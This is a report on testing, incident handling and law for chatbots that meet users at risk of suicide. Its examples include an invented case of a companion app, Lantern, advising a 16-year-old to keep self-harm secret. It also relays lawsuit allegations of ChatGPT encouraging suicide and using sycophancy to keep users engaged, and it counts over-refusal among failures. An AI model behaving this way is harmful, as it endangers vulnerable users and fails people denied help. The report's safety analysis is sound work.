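| Product, model version, dates, account type and system prompt | The result may not hold for another version or another company's app |
| Definitions of failure, and who wrote them | "Safe" may mean only that no forbidden content appeared |
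| Number of profiles as well as conversations | Thousands of conversations may come from a handful of people |
| Users' ages, languages and openness about their risk | An average can hide the groups that the chatbot serves badly |
| Length of conversations, and failure rates early and late | Short tests miss faults that appear later |
| Separate counts for encouragement, omissions and over-refusal | Fewer refusals can offset more dangerous replies in a single score |
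| The grader's recall and false flags, checked by clinicians | Without them, nobody can correct the reported rate |
| Raw numbers and margins of error | "50% safer" may describe a change from four failures to two |
| What the interface did after each bad reply | A blocked reply and a banner beside a harmful one are different outcomes |
| Who paid, and which results the company left out | A company can run several tests and publish the best |

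The report should describe dangerous test conversations only in general terms. Mock and colleagues withheld their full scenarios because some involve requests for suicide methods, and Liao and colleagues share their data only with verified researchers. Outside reviewers can inspect the full material under a similar restriction.

Companies know their own products best and can test a model before anyone else has it. But they also choose the questions, the pass mark and what to publish. Outside testers have less reason to favour a good result, and they can put competing products through the same conversations. They should run some tests from ordinary accounts that the company cannot identify, so that it cannot give them special treatment. They also need access to internal logs to tell whether a classifier missed a crisis or flagged it and the product failed to respond.

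The benchmark has to be independent too. Spring Health created VERA-MH and employs all the researchers who validated it. The company published the code and invited public comments for 60 days, so outsiders can examine the benchmark, but validation by clinicians unaffiliated with the company would be more convincing.

Shared benchmarks make results comparable, which companies' own scores rarely are, but they also give companies a reason to train for the test. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, but its 100 profiles are public and fixed, and Belli and colleagues acknowledge that developers could tune a model to them or report only their best results. One remedy is to publish the grading rules and some practice profiles, while an outside body keeps the other profiles secret and replaces them regularly. Small companies could then use the published material at little cost, and a model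 trained only on the practice profiles would do noticeably worse on the hidden ones.

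## Reporting incidents and meeting legal duties

Even good tests will miss some failures, and a company can fix those only if it learns about them. Here, an *incident* is any case where a chatbot service encouraged self-harm, missed a clear warning sign or failed to provide a protection it had promised, whether or not anyone was harmed. The Nomi report counts as an incident even though the user was only testing the app, because the same reply could have reached somebody in danger.

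### From a report to a repair

A deployer can handle incidents in eight steps:

1. Make reporting easy. Put a link in the chat and on a public page that works without an account, since a relative or friend may find the conversation first. Ask at the top whether anyone is in danger now, and show crisis contacts beside the question.
2. Sort the report by severity, using the table below.
3. Preserve the conversation, along with the model version, system prompt, classifier scores and a record of what the screen showed. Stop any automatic deletion.
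4. Contain the fault with the narrowest change that works, such as switching off one persona. Save the evidence first if that takes only minutes, because the change may make the failure impossible to reproduce.
5. Find out which protection failed by following the message from the system prompt to the screen. Then search for the same failure in other conversations.
6. Correct the cause, and make one named person responsible for the repair.
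7. Turn the case into a test. Change the personal details, vary the wording, confirm that the old version fails, and run the test before every later release.
8. Tell the person who reported it, the model's developer, any regulator that the law specifies and, for serious faults, the public.

| Level | What it covers | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Someone may be in danger now, or has died or suffered serious injury | A trained reviewer responds within minutes |
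| Serious | The service encouraged self-harm, with no sign of current danger | Preserve and contain on the same day |
| Moderate | A missed warning sign, a wrong helpline or an alert that never arrived | Begin the review within three days |
| Near miss | One protection failed and another made up for it | Review every week for patterns |

Near misses are easy to ignore because nobody complains about them. The Ash audit found 77 conversations in which the classifier made a mistake but the model made up for it. A company that records such cases as successes won't learn from them where its classifier is weak.

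When a user or third party raises a concern, Anthropic assesses how specific and imminent the suicide risk is. Its published protocol gives no deadline for a response and no address for reports.

### An invented incident

Suppose that in September 2027 a small Californian company runs a companion app called Lantern on another firm's model. At 7:40 on a Tuesday evening, a man reports through the company's public form that his 16-year-old sister has been injuring herself, and that her Lantern chatbot told her not to mention it to the school counsellor. She is at home with their mother, whose account is linked to hers.

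The report is urgent because a child has injured herself. A trained reviewer calls the brother within 15 minutes, asks whether his sister is safe, gives him a crisis line's number and recommends that the family get medical advice about the injuries. The reviewer reveals nothing from the account because she can't yet confirm who he is. By 8:30 an engineer has saved the conversation and its technical record. He then withdraws the persona and leaves the other companions running.

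The next day, the team traces the failure. The classifier had detected the girl's disclosure and scored it at 0.72, high enough to show the crisis banner and switch to a safer model. She closed the banner, and the safer model never took over because an update three weeks earlier had skipped this persona. The persona's instructions described every chat as "just between us", and the original model followed them. A separate check on replies looked for information about methods and praise of self-harm, but not for advice to keep self-harm secret. The threshold for involving a reviewer was 0.9, so no person saw the chat.

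The company expands its check on replies to catch advice to keep self-harm secret, then runs the new version on replies from the past 30 days. It flags 64 replies. Two reviewers read them without seeing names and confirm 23, from 17 accounts. The next time those users open the app, they see a short notice saying that the companion was wrong to advise secrecy about self-harm and giving a crisis line.

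The team then writes 50 versions of the conversation with different ages, wording and personas. The old service fails 21 of them, while the corrected one fails two, both in Spanish. The team extends the check and runs all 50 again without a failure. The true failure rate could still be about 6% (3 ÷ 50), or higher if the versions closely resemble one another, so the team adds 250 conversations from new profiles before restoring the persona.

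Lantern notified the mother on the first evening, after checking the conversation for signs that the home was unsafe and telling the girl that it would do so. It also keeps the record for three years. California law will by then require both the notification and the record-keeping when a company knows that a child has seriously harmed herself "based on" her conversations. That phrase could mean that the conversations led to the harm, or only that the company learned of the harm from them, and Lantern acts without waiting for a court to decide. It sends the faulty reply to the model's developer without the girl's details, explains the fault and the repair to her brother, and publishes a short summary a month later.

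### What to record and what to keep private

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The messages and replies in order, with times | Shows whether the danger built up or came in one reply |
| Model version, system prompt, persona and classifier version | Lets engineers reproduce the failure |
| Risk scores, thresholds and the action taken | Separates a missed warning from a warning that led to nothing |
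| What appeared on the screen, and who received an alert | Shows what the user could actually have acted on |
| Age group, country, language and type of account | Reveals groups that the service protects badly |
| The known outcome, and how the company knows it | Keeps allegations apart from established facts |
| Encouragement, omission or over-refusal | Stops a single total from mixing different faults |
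| The repair, the person responsible and the test results | Lets someone check later that the repair lasted |

Engineers rarely need to know a person's name to find out why a banner failed, so the company should keep this record under a random number and store the person's identity in a separate file that only a few people can open. Software should log each time they open it.

A public summary needs more than the name removed, because the combination of a person's town, hobbies and date of death may still identify them. The company can paraphrase the chat, give an age range and publish several cases together. It should leave out methods and any suggestion that one conversation explains a death. If the family could still recognise the case, the company should ask them before publishing.

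Requests from relatives are harder because the person asking may be a parent trying to protect a child or a violent partner pretending to be worried. Staff can accept a report from anyone without disclosing anything in return. After a death, though, the next of kin need a way to request the conversation without suing, and the company has to weigh their request against what the person might have wanted to keep private. If a living user asks for deletion while an investigation is open, the company should explain what it is keeping, why, and when it will delete it.

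### Where incidents come to light now

Company reports cover the most users, but they include only what the company chose to count. OpenAI's weekly estimate of users at risk, for example, doesn't include how often ChatGPT replied badly to them. Regulators can ask for more data, as eSafety did in Australia, but some companies have no error rates to report.

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents from many companies. Anyone can submit an incident, and the entries are based largely on press coverage. Researchers can use the database to find types of failure that recur across products. They can't reliably estimate how often those failures happen from it, because the number of entries rises with journalists' interest and one entry may describe a single conversation or a fault that affected thousands.

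Reporters find cases that companies have not disclosed, and they can test a product without its maker's help. But they depend on someone finding the conversation and being willing to talk to them. In Sophie Rottenberg's case, a friend happened to look through her laptop, and her mother was a journalist. Families who cannot access a dead relative's account, or who speak a language that few reporters work in, are much less likely to appear in the press.

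Lawsuits produce the most detail, since plaintiffs can demand internal documents. But they come late, mostly involve deaths and severe injuries, and need a lawyer who thinks the case can succeed. A settlement may also keep the documents from the public. All of these channels are likely to miss a user who received a terrible reply, closed the app and told nobody, so a company must also search its chatbot's conversations.

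### State laws on companion chatbots

By July 2026, 12 US states had passed some form of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. These laws mostly regulate the "operator", which is roughly the deployer.

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors. The law covers systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). That could include a general assistant as well as an app sold as a friend. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. Operators must warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

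New York's companion law is older but narrower. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers only systems that do all three of the following: remember past interactions to personalise later ones, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so the maker of a general assistant could argue that the law does not apply. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025) contains the duty to detect self-harm risk, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the notices. New York State Senate's *Section 1703* (2025) sets the penalties, which go into a suicide prevention fund.

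Washington's governor signed HB 2225 on 24 March 2026, and both the attorney general and private individuals can enforce it, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) is the only one of these three laws to name eating disorders among the risks that an operator must detect. It also requires reasonable measures to stop companions from simulating distress when a user wants to leave or encouraging minors to keep things from their parents. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns companies that complying with California's law does not guarantee compliance with Washington's or with the one Oregon enacted a week later.

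California and New York have since passed stricter laws for minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October. It lists 12 kinds of unsafe feature and covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies (New York State Senate, 2026, *S. 9051--B*).

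| Law and start date | Crisis duties | Notices and breaks | Reporting | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law, November 2025 | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm; refer users to crisis services | Not-human notice at the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | None | Attorney general: up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243, January 2026 | Maintain and publish a protocol to prevent self-harm content and refer users to crisis services | AI notice if users could be misled; for known minors, a break reminder every three hours | Annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027 | Injured users: actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |
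| Washington HB 2225, January 2027 | Detect risk, refer users, prevent encouragement and publish the protocol | AI notice at the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors | Publish the number of crisis referrals in the previous year | Attorney general and private suits; courts may triple damages |
| New York law on minors, January 2027 | Bar replies that promote self-harm, secrecy or avoiding help | Bar chatbots from posing as human | Attorney general's website takes complaints | Attorney general: up to $25,000 per violation |
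| California Adam's Law, main duties July 2027 | Refer minors to crisis services; act on imminent threats | By default, one hour per session and two hours a day; periodic AI notices | A channel for third parties to report incidents; risk assessments and independent audits | Public prosecutors; children who suffer actual harm, or their parents |

### Gaps in the duties

The yearly count of crisis referrals does not measure safety, because it combines correct detections with false alarms and leaves out harmful replies. Suppose two services each have 1,000 users at risk. The first detects 900 of them and shows 20,000 unnecessary banners, so it reports 20,900 referrals. The second detects 300 and shows 2,000 unnecessary banners, so it reports 2,300. The first looks worse because it reports about nine times as many referrals, although it detected three times as many of the users who needed help.

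According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 243 would also have required operators to undergo regular outside audits and to report how often suicidal ideation arose, whether the user expressed it or the chatbot prompted it. The enacted law still requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation but does not require them to report the measurements. A company can publish them voluntarily, along with the number of confirmed encouragements and omissions.

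Some companies may also be unprepared for the first reports. California's annual reporting duty begins on 1 July 2027 and covers the preceding calendar year, so the first report should count referrals from 2026. Washington's requirement to publish the previous year's total also appears to cover 2026. Deployers that have not kept a count of these referrals will have to reconstruct it.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's separate duties for known minors, including the break reminder. It sets no start date for the deletion, and California laws usually take effect on the following 1 January, but the new duties on breaks don't begin until 1 July 2027. No California statute therefore seems to require break reminders for minors in the first half of 2027, so deployers should keep their existing reminders running during that period.

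Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that an operator must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the statute requires it to notify a linked parent (unless that could put the child at risk of serious harm), connect the child directly to a crisis line, or do both. Lecher writes that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute lets them use the crisis line instead.

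That choice affects when the company must preserve the conversation as evidence. A company that sends the notice must preserve it for three years. One that offers only the crisis line does not have to preserve it under this provision until it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. Deployers should preserve the conversation in both cases, because the review needs the same evidence.

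New York's new law could hinder suicide prevention. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health that the minor gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This stops a companion from exploiting what a minor confided in the past, but on its plain wording it also seems to bar OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one chat to another. California avoids this conflict by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its limits on memory. New York also bans unsolicited questions about emotions, which could make a cautious company hesitate to let its chatbot ask a teenager who has only hinted at suicide what they mean. Gluck told LaCasse that it was unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The attorney general can issue rules under the law, and an explicit exception for suicide prevention would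 resolve both problems.

Congress had passed no comparable law by late October 2026. In December 2025 an executive order directed the US Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws on the grounds that they burden interstate commerce or free speech. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* points out that the order, unlike an act of Congress, cannot override state law. Companies still have to comply with a state statute unless a court blocks it or Congress replaces it.

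### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses different terms for these roles. It calls a company that sells a chatbot under its own name the *provider*, even when the company builds on another firm's model. A *deployer* is an organisation, such as a school, that uses the chatbot in its own work.

Article 50 requires the provider to design the chatbot so that people know they are dealing with an AI by the time they first interact with it. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and protects adults as well as children. It does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person, and it sets no schedule for repeated reminders.

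The Act's reporting duties apply to fewer companies. Article 73 requires providers of *high-risk* systems to report serious incidents, including malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health. They must report to the authorities in the country where the incident occurred, within 15 days of learning of it or within ten for a death. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, education and policing, but not ordinary companion chatbots. A chatbot that qualifies as a medical device may be high-risk, and medical device law has its own reporting rules. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, so a provider has to check which date now applies to its product.

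Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as posing *systemic risk*. They must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Under a voluntary code of practice, signatories have 10 days to make a first report of a death and 15 days for serious harm to health.

A small company that builds a companion on one of these models may therefore have no duty to report a death, while the model's developer does. But the small company has the record of the conversation and hears from the family. The developer's contract should require the company to report serious incidents to the developer within a day or two, with enough technical detail to investigate and no more personal information than necessary.

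### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Plaintiffs filed four of the latest suits in the coordinated San Francisco proceeding on 14 October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents the plaintiffs, describes three of them. Their claims include product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy, wrongful death and deliberately encouraging suicide. Two plaintiffs say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, from which they are recovering.

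The third suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His family allege that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him he could not live a good life. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, his father says the chatbot made his son believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. This is only one side's account, and suicide rarely has a single cause. If it is accurate, a classifier that looks for disclosures of suicidal intent might have found little to flag, because the danger lay in the conclusions the conversations were leading him toward.

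Also on 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. They coordinated the suits and share lawyers. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims in parallel (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

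The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples include promoting or failing to discourage suicide, giving dangerous medical advice, and encouraging delusions. They also say that sycophancy and imitation of human emotion served to keep people using ChatGPT, and that the company collected children's data without proper consent. Other parts of the suits, such as those about autonomous agents that commit computer crimes, do not concern self-harm.

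In their wrongful death claims, the families need to connect ChatGPT's replies to a particular injury, and OpenAI argues that the user was already at risk or had found the same information elsewhere. The states allege deception, so they can concentrate on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time. They may win without establishing why any one person died, and that verdict would add little to what is known about causation.

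Free speech could also be less of an obstacle for the states than for families. If chatbot output counts as protected speech, a family that objects to the chatbot's words faces a serious constitutional obstacle. The judge in Megan Garcia's suit declined at an early stage to hold that it does, but that ruling binds no other court. The states mainly target misleading statements about a product, which get much weaker protection under US law. Families can reduce the obstacle by challenging design choices, such as the absence of a parental alert. To defeat such claims under product liability law, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, but that argument would not defeat a negligence claim.

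None of these suits has yet produced a verdict, but a design team should treat the allegations as failures to test for. Without waiting for the outcome, it can check whether its own chatbot advises secrecy or draws a teenager into hopelessness.

### Whether liability exposes failures or hides them

Lawsuits have revealed facts that companies had not volunteered. The public knows about the alleged flags on Adam Raine's messages only because his parents sued. OpenAI's parental controls and Character.AI's restriction on minors also followed lawsuits. The risk of damages gives a company another reason to act on a report, since a jury will judge it more harshly if it ignored a warning.

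The same logic gives a company a reason to avoid receiving the warning or recording what it found. Saltz and Leibowicz report that AI labs work on these problems largely in isolation, and that legal sensitivity and competitive concerns limit what they share. If a frank review includes the sentence "our check missed this for three weeks", engineers can use it to fix the check, but a plaintiff's lawyer could also use it as evidence. SB 243 adds uncertainty because it does not define a violation. If one fault produces 500 bad replies that injure users, the minimum damages could be $1,000 or $500,000, depending on whether a court counts one violation or 500.

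Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* argues that the bill's undefined terms, enforced through consumer protection suits, encourage restrictions broad enough to catch harmless conversations. Chatbots could then needlessly refuse more requests from people in distress. The foundation prefers requirements that a regulator can test, and it counts the self-harm protocol and the notice that the chatbot is not human among the better ones. A legislature could therefore meet the foundation's objection by changing particular wording, without giving up liability.

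Nobody has measured which effect is stronger for chatbots. The known cases suggest that liability exposes deaths fairly well, though months or years later, but exposes near misses poorly, because nobody is injured and so nobody has a reason to sue. What a company risks by being candid is also greatest for near misses, relative to the pressure on it to disclose them.

Airlines must report accidents, while American pilots can report lesser errors to a confidential NASA system, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A chatbot law could similarly require companies to report deaths and serious injuries within days, punish concealment, and protect companies' analyses of near misses from use in court. The protection should cover only the analyses. If it also covered chat logs, a company could withhold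 evidence that a family needs by attaching the logs to an internal review.

None of the reporting provisions in the five state laws in the table creates a shared collection of individual failures that other companies could learn from. California's Adam's Law takes a partial step toward one by requiring operators to commission independent audits. The attorney general can obtain a report for cause, must keep it confidential, and will publish an annual summary from 2028.

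Companies can start exchanging the tests they build from incidents without waiting for a legislature. Lantern's 50 test conversations contain nothing the girl wrote and do not identify her, but another deployer could run them overnight to find out whether its own companion chatbots advise children to keep self-harm secret.
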